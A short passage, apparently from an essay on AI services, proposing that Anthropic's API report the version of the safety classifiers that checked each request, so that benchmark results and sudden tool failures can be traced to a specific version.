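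Reporting the version number would be the easiest improvement. Anthropic's API already names the model that answered, and it could also give the version of the classifiers that checked the request. Researchers could then report benchmark scores for a particular version of the service. If a developer's tool suddenly began to fail on crash reports, they could check whether the classifiers had changed before looking for a bug in their own code.
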